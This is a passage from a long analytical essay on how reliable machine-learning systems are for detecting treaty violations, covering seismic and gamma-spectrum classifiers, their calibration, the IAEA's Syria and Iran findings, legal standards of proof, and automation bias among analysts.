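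Where labels exist, they often record an analyst's opinion. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) used the same Pacific Northwest archive, where analysts label an event as an explosion if it resembles a shallow quarry blast and happens near a known quarry. Kharita and colleagues suspect that a small portion of the labels are wrong. If even one label in 1,000 is wrong, nobody can use the archive to demonstrate an error rate of 1 in 20,000.

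The test ban organisation has a similar archive. In the data used in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), the organisation's analysts rejected more than 58 percent of the seismic events that its software had assembled. That software uses wave physics and rules of thumb, not a trained model. The analysts' corrections are valuable training data, but testing a classifier against them can only measure how well it agrees with the analysts.

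### Learning from simulated tests

Some violations have no real examples available for testing a system. The test ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, which the nuclear powers largely take to mean any explosive experiment with a self-sustaining chain reaction. A state could set off a small amount of plutonium inside a sealed steel vessel with a yield of a few grams or kilograms of TNT. The global sensor network would almost certainly miss it, since experts often put the network's detection limit at around a ton of TNT.

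In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues asked whether inspectors could work out the yield afterwards with a detector outside the vessel. Fission leaves radioactive products that emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. A larger yield leaves more of these products relative to the remaining plutonium. But the gamma rays that reach the detector also depend on things the inspectors may not know, such as the mass of plutonium, the thickness of the steel and the time since the test.

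The team simulated 6.6 million combinations of these conditions and added random measurement noise to each one ten times, which made 66 million gamma spectra. From each spectrum they calculated 82 ratios between a line from the fission products and a line from plutonium. They then trained a set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, to predict whether the yield was above a chosen threshold.

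With the threshold at 1 kilogram of TNT, the classifier was right more than 95 percent of the time for yields 100 grams above or below it. With the threshold at 10 kilograms, it wrongly flagged 13 percent of the 9-kilogram tests and missed 2 percent of the 13-kilogram ones. Errors became very rare further from the threshold. So the classifier has no single false-positive rate, because the rate depends on how close a state's experiments come to the limit. A state that stays well below a 10-kilogram limit will hardly ever set it off, while one that tests at 9 kilograms will do so about one time in eight. For its main results, the team tested only yields within a factor of ten of the threshold, because easier cases would have inflated the scores.

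The error rates come from 66 million simulated cases, so chance hardly affects them. But the team had no real spectrum to try the classifier on. All of the simulated plutonium had the same composition, and all of the vessels were made of the same steel. The team also dropped spectra in which the plutonium line was too faint to detect, which removed a quarter of the cases with the smallest mass of plutonium. The published rates therefore don't apply to measurements in which the line is that faint.

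De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues trained a classifier only on vessels 5 to 6 centimetres thick and evaluated it on vessels of 3 to 8 centimetres. It did worse than one trained on the full range. Narrow training ranges for the plutonium mass and for the time since the test also worsened performance. They therefore recommend broad training ranges. This seems right, but it protects only against the unknowns that someone thought to vary in training.

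### Moving a classifier to another region

Seismologists have plenty of real recordings, so they can measure how much worse a classifier performs in a new region. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves, or S-waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces mostly compression waves, or P-waves. Classifiers use this difference, but the rock along the way weakens and scatters both kinds of wave in ways that vary from place to place. Harding, Preston and Eliassi point out in *Exploring deep learning methods for characterizing near-source characteristics of buried explosions* that the thresholds for telling explosions from earthquakes also differ between hard and soft rock at the source.

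The clearest recent figures come from Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who in *Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Earthquake and Explosion Classification* trained three networks on 28,421 events that stations in Fujian province, China, recorded from 2010 to 2022. The best network reached 97 percent accuracy. On events from 2023 in Fujian, accuracy was 94.9 percent for single stations and 98.8 percent when they averaged the stations' results. It was 85.9 percent in Shandong, another Chinese province, and 87.9 percent in Utah. If these last two figures are also for single stations, the error rate rose from 5 percent in Fujian to 14 percent in Shandong and 12 percent in Utah. If the error rate is also the same for earthquakes and explosions, the likelihood ratio of an "explosion" verdict drops from about 19 in Fujian to about 6 in Shandong. The system did slightly better in Utah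 than in Shandong, which suggests that distance is a poor guide to how well a classifier will transfer.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025), Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues tested a US-trained network on data from the Kiruna mine in northern Sweden. Its accuracy fell below 90 percent, while networks trained on Kiruna data reached 90 percent or more. The researchers could not tell whether differences in the rock or in the blasting caused the drop. The American explosions were single charges in boreholes near the surface, whereas the Swedish miners fired theirs in quick succession 800 to 900 metres down. A state accusing another would face the same ambiguity, usually with less information about how the other country's miners work.

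Transfer sometimes works. One of the networks that Kharita and colleagues tested was more than 92 percent accurate on outside data, which included landslides and avalanches from around the world and blasts recorded at close range. But a different network had done best in the Pacific Northwest, so a developer who relied on the test there would have picked the wrong one. The problem also affects the simpler task of detecting an earthquake at all, rather than classifying it. Abdel Rehem and Arora report in *Survey in Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake Detection* that, in regions absent from the training data, the deep-learning models did worse than the classic method, which compares the latest few seconds of shaking with a longer average.

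*Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) treats such mismatch as normal in seismology and recommends tests that leave out one whole region at a time. This is much better than splitting recordings at random, but it still provides few observations. A developer with a million recordings from eight regions has only eight observations of how the classifier performs in a new region, and has to predict its performance in a ninth from those.

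The usual remedy is to retrain the system on local examples. *Deep learning and transfer learning of earthquake and quarry blast discrimination* retrained a Californian model on labelled events from eastern Kentucky, where it reached 97.35 percent accuracy for single stations. *Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling* notes that retraining requires a catalogue of events from the new region. There is little reason for an accused state to hand over a labelled catalogue of its explosions, or for its accusers to trust one.

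Without such a catalogue, developers can use simulations. For the area of China close to North Korea's test site, *Learning Event Classification in North-East China Using Augmented Data* (2025) added artificial seismograms to the few recorded explosions. Developers can also build in physics that should hold everywhere. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that a network also given physics-based measurements did better in new regions than one that learned from the recordings alone. Both methods probably reduce the loss of accuracy, but neither measures how much of it remains in a country with no test cases.

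### When the test itself is too easy

A test can also be misleading for the country where it was carried out. Leakage means that information about the test cases gets into the training data, so that the system partly memorises the answers. For example, several stations may record the same blast. If some of those recordings are in the training set and others are in the test set, the network can do well by recognising that blast. Kharita and colleagues checked that no event appeared in both sets, and de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues kept the ten noisy copies of each spectrum in the same set. Nuclear tests need more care, because states reuse their test sites. *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination* (2025) therefore separated its training and test data by location or by individual test. Otherwise a network could learn what signals from one site look like, which would be useless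 in a country with no known site.

*Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (2023), by Anderson, Stewart and colleagues at four US national laboratories, describes a slower kind of leakage. Where data are scarce, developers tend to reuse the same test cases after every change to a system, gradually fitting it to those cases. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 300 innocent cases, and each version would wrongly flag 3 percent of innocent cases in the long run. The versions will average nine false alarms, but if their errors are unrelated, the best one will typically raise only about four. A developer who picks that version will report a false-positive rate of about 1.3 percent instead of 3 percent.

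One example in the paper shows how small test sets in this field can be. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained a network to classify spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in a signal change over time, and then added noise. As the noise rose from 0.05 to 0.25 on their scale, the network's accuracy fell from 84.38 to 25 percent. A modified network's accuracy fell from 87.50 to 40.62 percent, and Anderson and colleagues present this as a large gain in robustness. All four percentages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the researchers tested on only 32 spectrograms. If so, the two networks differed by a single spectrogram at the lowest noise level.

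The results of even a sound test go out of date as factories, sensors and trade patterns change. Anderson and colleagues recommend monitoring the spread of a system's scores after deployment and rechecking its calibration, but rechecking requires new cases for which the correct answer is known.

### Why a score of 0.99 need not mean 99 percent

Many classifiers attach a score between 0 and 1 to each label. A score of 0.99 means a 99 percent chance of a violation only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often its labels turn out to be correct. Of all the cases with a score of 0.99, for example, 99 percent would have to be real violations.

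Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, and a developer can change the scores without changing the evidence. Srivastava and colleagues used label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by training the network toward a score a little above 0.9, instead of 1, even when the label is certain. Another developer might leave it out and get 0.99 for the same recording.

A classifier also has to choose among the categories it knows. Anderson and colleagues describe a network that was trained on everyday photographs and then given spectrograms, which it labelled "curtains". When the researchers mapped which parts of the image had influenced this result, they found the vertical stripes that experts would expect a good spectrogram classifier to use. An innocent activity missing from the training categories could get a confident label in the same way.

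A system that is perfectly calibrated in the laboratory is no longer calibrated in the field if violations are rarer there. Suppose half the test cases were violations and the system was perfectly calibrated on them. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1, and since the odds before the score were even, the likelihood ratio is 99, close to the 95 in the earlier example. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same score means a probability of only about 9 percent. An analyst who knows the base rate can make this correction if the likelihood ratio is the same in the new country, but the results from Shandong and Kiruna are reasons to doubt that it is.

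Developers often measure calibration by grouping cases by score, comparing each group's average score with its share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps. Anderson and colleagues report an average gap of about 13 percentage points for a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory model that sorts abstracts of research articles into 60 disciplines. The researchers had set several methods to roughly that level to compare them on other measures, so a smaller gap may be possible. They could calculate the gap because they had a large archive of abstracts with known disciplines. By the rule of three, showing that a score of 0.99 means at least 99 percent would take about 300 cases with that score, all confirmed violations, but the IAEA has had about eight noncompliance cases in a quarter of a century.

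### Explosions set off to be measured

Because confirmed violations are rare, governments sometimes create their own test cases. On September 30, 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. The experiment focused on decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground chamber, instead of packing it tightly into the rock, so that a much weaker shock enters the ground (NNSA, 2026). The United States accuses China of conducting such a test in 2020, which China denies, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). NNSA intends to use the data to check scientific models and refine detection algorithms, though its statement doesn't mention machine learning.

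The explosion appears to be the second of three planned for the same tunnel and described in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024). Each uses the same charge, about 13.6 tons of explosive. (Los Alamos National Laboratory gives 16.3 tons for the first, possibly as a TNT equivalent.) In October 2023 the team packed sand around the charge so that the shock went straight into the rock. The plan was to place the charge in a half-dome chamber with a radius of 11 metres in 2026, and in one of 3.8 metres in 2027. Since the charge is the same and the rock is similar, most of the difference between the signals should come from the chamber.

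The researchers have unusually good ground truth because they know the time, the place, the charge and the shape of the chamber. Their planned network of instruments extends from 10 centimetres to 375 kilometres from the explosion. They can measure how much the chamber muffled the explosion and compare that with their simulations' predictions. If the simulations are wrong about rock that the laboratories have studied for decades, nobody should trust them for rock that the laboratories have never sampled.

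A correct prediction would also support the simulations elsewhere, but less strongly. The tunnel runs through layers of tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, and the planners chose it partly because its rock matches that of past Nevada tests. In another country, the rock around the chamber and between the chamber and the sensors may be different. To apply the Nevada results there, analysts have to estimate the properties of that rock for the simulation, perhaps from geological maps and recordings of past earthquakes, and errors in those estimates affect the simulation's results. A chemical explosion is also an imperfect substitute for a nuclear one, and one purpose of the series is to learn how to recognise chemical explosions.

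Three explosions count as only three cases, even if hundreds of sensors record each one. A classifier that caught all three could have a sensitivity as low as 37 percent, even for explosions just like these. The experiments also include no innocent events, so they can't show how often a classifier would raise a false alarm. To estimate that, analysts need recordings of earthquakes and mine blasts from the accused country. Foreign stations record many of these, but often nobody abroad can be certain which is which.

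## How sure must an accuser be?

Even when an accuser has a trustworthy probability that a state has cheated, somebody has to decide whether it is high enough to justify a charge. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's Board of Governors decides by vote, and no rule specifies how sure the governors must be. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that the term "non-compliance" doesn't appear in the NPT or in safeguards agreements.

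### How "very likely" became a finding against Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following April the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a secret nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited in June 2008. Syria then refused to discuss the building substantively. In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, the agency's Director General, concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and on June 9 the Board found Syria in noncompliance.

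The case against Syria was made without machine learning. Amano compared US intelligence, mainly aerial photographs, with information that was already public, according to Hibbs's *The IAEA and Syria* (2011). The Board's resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), also cites particles of processed uranium at the site, Syria's procurement activities, and its failure to document its claim that the building was not nuclear.

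The preamble to the Board's resolution repeats the agency's view that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Later in the text, the Board drops the qualifier and "finds" that Syria's "undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" breached its safeguards agreement. A vote has to end in a yes or a no, so the Board had to move from a probability to a definite answer. But the governors never stated what probability they treated as sufficient.

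Seventeen countries voted for the resolution and six against, with 11 abstentions and one absence. Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports that diplomats from abstaining countries objected that "very likely" was not definitive. Amano conceded that the agency lacked "absolute proof" but considered the case solid enough to act on (KUNC's *Syria Nuclear Probe Heads To U.N. Security Council* (2011)). Hibbs reports that the agency had told the doubters in May that its safeguards experts were virtually certain, and that cautious lawyers had added "very likely". If so, the published phrase understated the experts' confidence, and other governments used it as a reason for doubt.

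A numerical probability might have helped the governors more than "very likely." US intelligence agencies use that phrase for probabilities of 80 to 95 percent, but nothing suggests that Amano was using their scale. A governor who wanted to be 90 percent sure could not have told from the phrase whether the evidence met that standard.

The proof came 15 years later, after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and Syria's new leaders gave the agency access. It found around 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, mostly reactor fuel (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). In September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in noncompliance. Britain's delegate told the meeting "we now know" that Assad's government had built an undeclared reactor (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). Yet the agency's new report still described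 this as "very likely", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. The phrase apparently reflects institutional caution at least as much as the strength of the evidence.

The charge against Syria was correct, but one correct charge can't show that the standard of proof behind it was sound. An accuser who brings charges when guilt is 85 percent likely will usually be right but will accuse an innocent state in about one case out of seven.

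### A different kind of charge against Iran

On June 12, 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote because they had not paid enough of their contributions (AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025)).

The finding about Iran was narrower than the one about Syria. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the governors defined the breach as Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities. Separately, they found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons, but they did not find that Iran had diverted any.

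Noncooperation is much easier to prove than a weapons programme, because the agency has its own record of what it asked and what Iran answered. Inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared sites, and the agency concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018. Somebody then removed it, and the agency doesn't know where it went. In 2023 Iran suggested sabotage as a possible source of the particles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). To sustain its charge, the Board had to show that Iran had not given a technically credible explanation, but it did not have to prove that nobody had sabotaged the sites. It had already adopted five resolutions without a formal finding before it made the charge.

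A weakness of framing a charge this way is that it partly shifts the burden of proof to the accused. An innocent government with poor records might be unable to explain old contamination. Japan cooperated with the agency and still needed many years to explain the plutonium missing at Tokai. Poor records are a less convincing excuse for Iran, because the Board also cited Iran's efforts to clean up the locations before inspectors could examine them.

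### Reasonable grounds and conclusive proof

The OPCW's investigators have a stated standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". In 2020 they applied it to chemical attacks in Syria in March 2017 and concluded that government forces were responsible. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally charged a member state with using chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A year later they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018 (Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021)).

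The OPCW said in a statement, reported by the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, that international fact-finding bodies consistently use this standard. It requires enough reliable information to convince a careful observer, but investigators don't have to exclude every other explanation. In criminal justice, a similar standard often justifies an arrest warrant, and the trial that follows uses a stricter one. An accused state seldom gets that trial, so most of the public treats the investigators' report as the verdict.

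The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, requires stronger proof for graver charges. Its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. It relied on a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines loaded onto two ships. The Court held that so grave a charge required more certainty than this. It still held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, because Albania must have known about the mines. Albania watched the channel closely, and experts sent by the Court to the coast concluded that lookouts would have noticed any minelaying.

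Nobody produced direct proof that Albania knew. The judges reasoned that a victim often can't obtain such proof when another state controls the territory, so it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. This did not lower the certainty Britain had to reach, because the inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". An accuser who has only satellite images or distant seismic records is in a similar position.

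In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide. For the lesser charge of failing to prevent it, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. It found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide but had not committed it.

The International Court of Justice first held a state directly responsible for committing genocide in November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. The judges inferred Myanmar's intent from its conduct, and the vote was nine to six (Amos (2026), in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*). Under the Court's test, genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The judges agreed on this strict, explicit test but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed, according to Klamberg (2026), in *The Only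 Reasonable Inference*. Klamberg wants courts to adopt a method for checking whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation would rule out genocide.

That advice applies to arms control better than the law of intent does. Syria breached its agreement by building a reactor without declaring it, whatever the reactor was for. In 2026 Grossi called the design very efficient at producing material for weapons, but added that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

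### The vocabulary of US compliance reports

The US State Department's annual report uses different phrases for different degrees of confidence. The examples in this table come from the 2019 and 2020 editions, as quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*.

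| Phrase | What the department applied it to |
|---|---|
| "has determined" | Russia's violation of the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range |
| "assesses" | North Korea's possession of an offensive biological weapons programme |
| "raises concerns" | China's biological research with possible military uses |
| "does not have sufficient information to determine" | Whether China eliminated an earlier biological weapons programme |
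| "cannot rule out the possibility" | Activities at China's nuclear test site that break its promise not to test |

None of these phrases comes with a probability. The last one would fit almost any state with a closed test site, including a state that has kept to the treaty, so by itself it is hardly evidence of a violation.

The Federation of American Scientists complains that the 2020 edition gave no public evidence for its claims about Russian and Chinese nuclear testing and left the details to a classified annex. Outsiders can therefore analyse only small changes in wording. In 2019 the department wrote that Russia had "probably" conducted nuclear weapons-related tests. In 2020 it dropped "probably" and asserted that Russian experiments had created nuclear yield, but added that it did not know "how many, if any" self-sustaining experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. Kimball (2020),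 in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, reads this as a partial retreat. It could equally be a firmer claim about earlier years combined with ignorance about 2019, and readers can't tell which without the evidence.

The 2020 edition also accused China of blocking data from monitoring stations on its territory. A spokeswoman for the test ban organisation, quoted by Kimball, said that all the certified stations there stopped transmitting in 2018, when their testing and certification ended, and resumed in August 2019 after the operators had agreed on new contracts. The interruption was poor evidence of cheating, although software looking for anomalies would have been right to flag it.

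The department published far more about the INF violation. It named the missile and described how Russia had flown it to long range from a fixed launcher and then to shorter range from a mobile one. The treaty permitted long-range flights from fixed launchers for some other missiles. The department also listed more than 30 meetings with senior Russian officials. The Federation of American Scientists opposed the US decision to leave the treaty but agreed that Russia was probably violating it.

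### Choosing a threshold

Decision theory can connect the required certainty to what is at stake. Let p be the probability of a violation, F the cost of charging an innocent state, and M the cost of failing to charge a guilty one. A charge has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, while silence has an expected cost of p × M. The charge is the cheaper option when

p / (1 − p) > F / M

If a false charge does nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the odds of guilt have to exceed 9 to 1 to justify an accusation, which means a probability above 90 percent.

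The same rule applies to milder and harsher steps, with F as the harm from taking the step against an innocent state and M as the harm from not taking it against a guilty one. The ratios of these harms in the table are invented, and the last column uses the earlier base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Step | F / M | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | 1/99 | 1% | 10 |
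| Inspection request | 1/19 | 5% | 53 |
| Public charge | 9 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Use of force | 99 | 99% | 99,000 |

The detector in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 95, and one alarm brought the probability to about 9 percent. That is more than enough for a query or an inspection request, but far too low for a charge. If two such detectors with independent errors both raised an alarm, the probability would barely reach the threshold for a charge. The threshold in the last row is based only on consequences. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, however sure it is.

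An accuser can often wait before deciding whether to make a charge. Suppose an inspection would settle the matter within three months, and the delay would do a tenth as much harm as missing the violation altogether. M then falls to a tenth of its former value, F / M rises from 9 to 90, and a charge made now requires a probability of about 99 percent. An accuser who follows the rule will therefore nearly always request an inspection first. If the state refuses, the accuser can no longer wait for an inspection to settle the matter, and the threshold returns to 90 percent.

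Governments can also agree on the probability and still vote differently, because they disagree about how much harm a wrong decision would do. Russia argued in 2011 that the Syrian site no longer existed and so posed no threat, which implies a low M. Supporters of the resolution thought that ignoring Syria's conduct would damage the credibility of inspections everywhere, so their M was high. Some of the abstentions that diplomats attributed to weak evidence may have reflected this disagreement instead.

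The Board has sometimes made an accusation in stages. In September 2005 it found Iran in noncompliance but did not report the case to the Security Council until February 2006, and it delayed reporting again after the 2025 finding. Each delay gave Iran a chance to cooperate before the more serious step of a report to the Council.

### Does waiting for proof reward concealment?

Syria is the best example for those who favour a low standard. Its government refused to cooperate after one visit, and the decisive evidence emerged only because that government later fell. If the Board had insisted on certainty in 2011, stonewalling would have worked. Olli Heinonen, who had led the agency's investigation in Syria, warned at the time that verification erodes when a state refuses to cooperate and the agency doesn't use all its powers.

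An accuser can count a state's refusal to give access as evidence of a violation without changing the threshold for making an accusation. Suppose guilty states refuse access 80 percent of the time and innocent ones 20 percent of the time, which gives a refusal a likelihood ratio of 4. If other evidence had already put the probability of a violation at 70 percent, a refusal would raise it to just over 90 percent. If the only other evidence were a single machine alarm, at the usual base rate, a refusal would raise the probability from 9 to only 28 percent. Innocent states also have reasons to refuse. Iran told the IAEA that answering some of its questions would expose secrets about conventional forces and missiles, and a state with no nuclear weapons work could have the same worry.

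The Syrian case is also weaker support for a low standard than it seems, because the Board voted under more uncertainty than it had to. The agency had not used all its powers. The United States urged Amano to demand a special inspection, but he did not. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, told Crail that a Syrian refusal "would have lent much more substance to the referral".

Those who want a high standard worry that a false charge could damage the treaty. Many non-aligned governments already distrusted the IAEA's technical judgement in 2011, according to Hibbs, and a false charge would have given them good reason to. A state can also use a charge as a pretext. The Federation of American Scientists accused the Trump administration of using compliance reports to justify leaving treaties. Israel reportedly used the 2025 finding on Iran to justify attacking it the next day. By the end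 of that month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons.

F can include the danger of war. If a false charge has a 5 percent chance of starting a war 99 times as harmful as a missed violation, F rises from 9 to about 14 and the threshold rises from 90 to 93 percent. With a 50 percent chance of war, the threshold is 98 percent.

However, a high standard of proof wouldn't have prevented either of these pretexts, because it protects against false charges much more than against the misuse of true ones. Russia probably was violating the INF Treaty, and Iran had failed to cooperate. But people could mistake Iran's proven noncooperation for proof of a weapons programme, which the Board had not alleged.

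On balance, the case for a high standard of proof is stronger when the accuser alleges a prohibited act, such as building a weapon. A state's concealment justifies early questions and inspection requests, which require little certainty. It can also support a separate charge of noncooperation, which the inspectorate can prove from its own files. An accuser who can bring that charge doesn't need to lower the standard for the more serious one.

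### Can a probability ever be enough?

Suppose a system achieved the false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000, and 95 percent of its alarms were therefore real violations. Under the decision rule, a government could publicly accuse every state whose site triggered an alarm. Many legal philosophers would object that a percentage like this, however high, can be the wrong kind of evidence.

The legal scholar Charles Nesson (1979) imagined 25 prisoners in a yard. One hides while the other 24 kill a guard, and a distant witness can't tell them apart. Each prisoner has a 96 percent chance of being guilty, yet most people would refuse to convict one on that basis. They might well convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right less often. L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) had raised the same difficulty about civil cases. In his example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. It is more likely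 than not that any given spectator sneaked in, but it seems wrong to make one pay damages on that basis.

One explanation is that evidence must have a suitable causal connection to the particular defendant's act, as Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). The ratio of 24 to 1 would be the same whatever this prisoner had done. By this test, an alarm from a satellite image is much better than the prison statistic, because a reactor under construction affects what the camera records. A model that scored states by their alliances or type of government would fail the test. Evidence that a company shared suppliers with listed buyers, as 3,080 Pakistani companies in the trade study did, falls somewhere in between.

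David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, ask whether the evidence would have been different if the defendant had been innocent. Applied to a treaty, this question concerns a single site, so an average error rate can't settle it. A classifier may make very few mistakes across a thousand factories and still raise an alarm at one unusual plant whether or not the plant does anything prohibited. They also connect their test to incentives, because if a court convicts people for belonging to a suspicious group, obeying the law no longer protects that group's members. This reasoning is especially strong for treaties, because verification exists largely to deter cheating, and a state that expects to be accused whatever it does has one less reason to comply.

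Martin Smith (2018), in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, compares kinds of evidence by what would need explaining if they were misleading. If an honest eyewitness names the wrong person, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a close resemblance. If the prisoner on trial happens to be the innocent one who hid, nothing needs explaining, because one of the prisoners had to be. A bare alarm with a known error rate resembles the prison case, since some innocent sites are bound to trigger alarms. The evidence is stronger once analysts can identify what triggered the alarm, such as a cooling pipe that leads to a river, because the pipe would need another explanation if the charge were false.

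Other writers doubt that there is a separate category of statistical evidence. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence depends on generalisations, including those about how often eyewitnesses are right. Courts also sometimes convict on statistics. In the English case *R v Adams*, the prosecution relied on a DNA match alone. Two juries convicted the defendant, although the victim did not identify him and he had an alibi. Defenders of the distinction can answer that the DNA passes the causal test because the culprit's own body left it.

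How sure an accuser must be depends on which standard applies. The IAEA Board has no fixed standard, so it can vote on a probability alone. A probability should also be enough for a query or an inspection request, since those steps take few resources and give the state a chance to answer. The International Court's test is harder to meet with a probability, because even at 95 percent there can be a reasonable innocent explanation that nobody has checked. To rule it out, the accuser needs to know what the system reacted to and what else at that site could have produced the same signal.

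## Do analysts correct the machine or defer to it?

An analyst usually has to find out what a system reacted to and whether something innocent could have caused it. The IAEA relies on this step when it says that software sorts information while people draw the conclusions. How well the step protects an innocent state depends on how often analysts notice the software's errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking when the machine flags nothing. An analyst with this bias might mistake moving scaffolding for a secret fuel transfer because the software flagged it, or overlook a real transfer because the software didn't. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

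People have died in war both when operators deferred to a machine and when they overrode one. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three friendly airmen. An automated aid had made an error, and standing practice favoured the automatic settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example of aversion to automation. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's own combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

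### Finding a T among the Ls

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has run experiments designed with safeguards inspectors in mind. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, showed online workers 120 cloudy grey pictures with ten letters in each. The workers had to say whether any letter was a T with a centred crossbar or all were L-like shapes with the bar off centre. In most of the experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly picked out. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, without using a model, to control how often the "software" was wrong and in what way.

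Without boxes, people were right about 80 percent of the time (79 percent in an earlier Sandia paper). The table shows how 208 other workers did with help of varying quality. The middle column, calculated from the design of the experiment, gives the score of somebody who never looked at the letters and answered "T" whenever there was a box.

| Pictures the software got right | Score from copying the software | Average score of people using it |
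|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% |
| 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 70% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

(Copying does better than the software because a third of the software's errors put the box on the wrong letter in a picture that did contain a T.)

Even software that was right only half the time raised people's scores from 80 to 87 percent. The Ts were hard to find, and a correct box saved people from searching for them. But the benefit of human review, shown by the gap between the last two columns, shrinks from 20 percentage points to nothing with the best software, because people made about as many new errors as they corrected.

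They also caught a smaller share of the software's errors as it improved. They rejected 97 percent of its false alarms when it was 80 percent accurate, but 89 percent when it was 90 percent accurate. Rejecting a false alarm took only a glance inside the box, so some people had evidently stopped looking. Misses were much harder to catch. People found 67 percent of the Ts that the 80-percent software missed, and 52 percent of those that the 90-percent software missed. Workers without software had found 74 percent of the Ts, so when the software missed a T, people did worse with it than without it.

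The evidence that better software makes people less watchful is shaky. It comes mostly from this one experiment, whose participants had a "master" rating for reliable work. In three later experiments with ordinary workers, the trend was weak or absent, and in two of them people caught more false alarms with the 90-percent software than with a less accurate version. The difference between false alarms and misses, however, appeared in every experiment.

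In Euratom's video review, inspectors could miss even more when the software fails to flag something. Sandia's workers saw every whole picture, but an inspector who closely reviews 11 events instead of 700 has much less chance of noticing what the software left out.

For a public charge, the false alarms matter more. The 2,000 sites in the earlier example produced about 100 false alarms and 9.5 real ones. Suppose analysts keep all the real ones and reject 89 percent of the false ones, as the master workers did with the 90-percent software. Then 11 false alarms remain, and the chance that an alarm is real rises from 9 to 46 percent. In one of the later experiments, ordinary workers using equally accurate software rejected only 55 percent of false alarms, which would leave 45 and raise the chance to only 17 percent. Human review is worth having in both cases, but both percentages are far below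 what a charge requires.

### Cooling towers and waveforms

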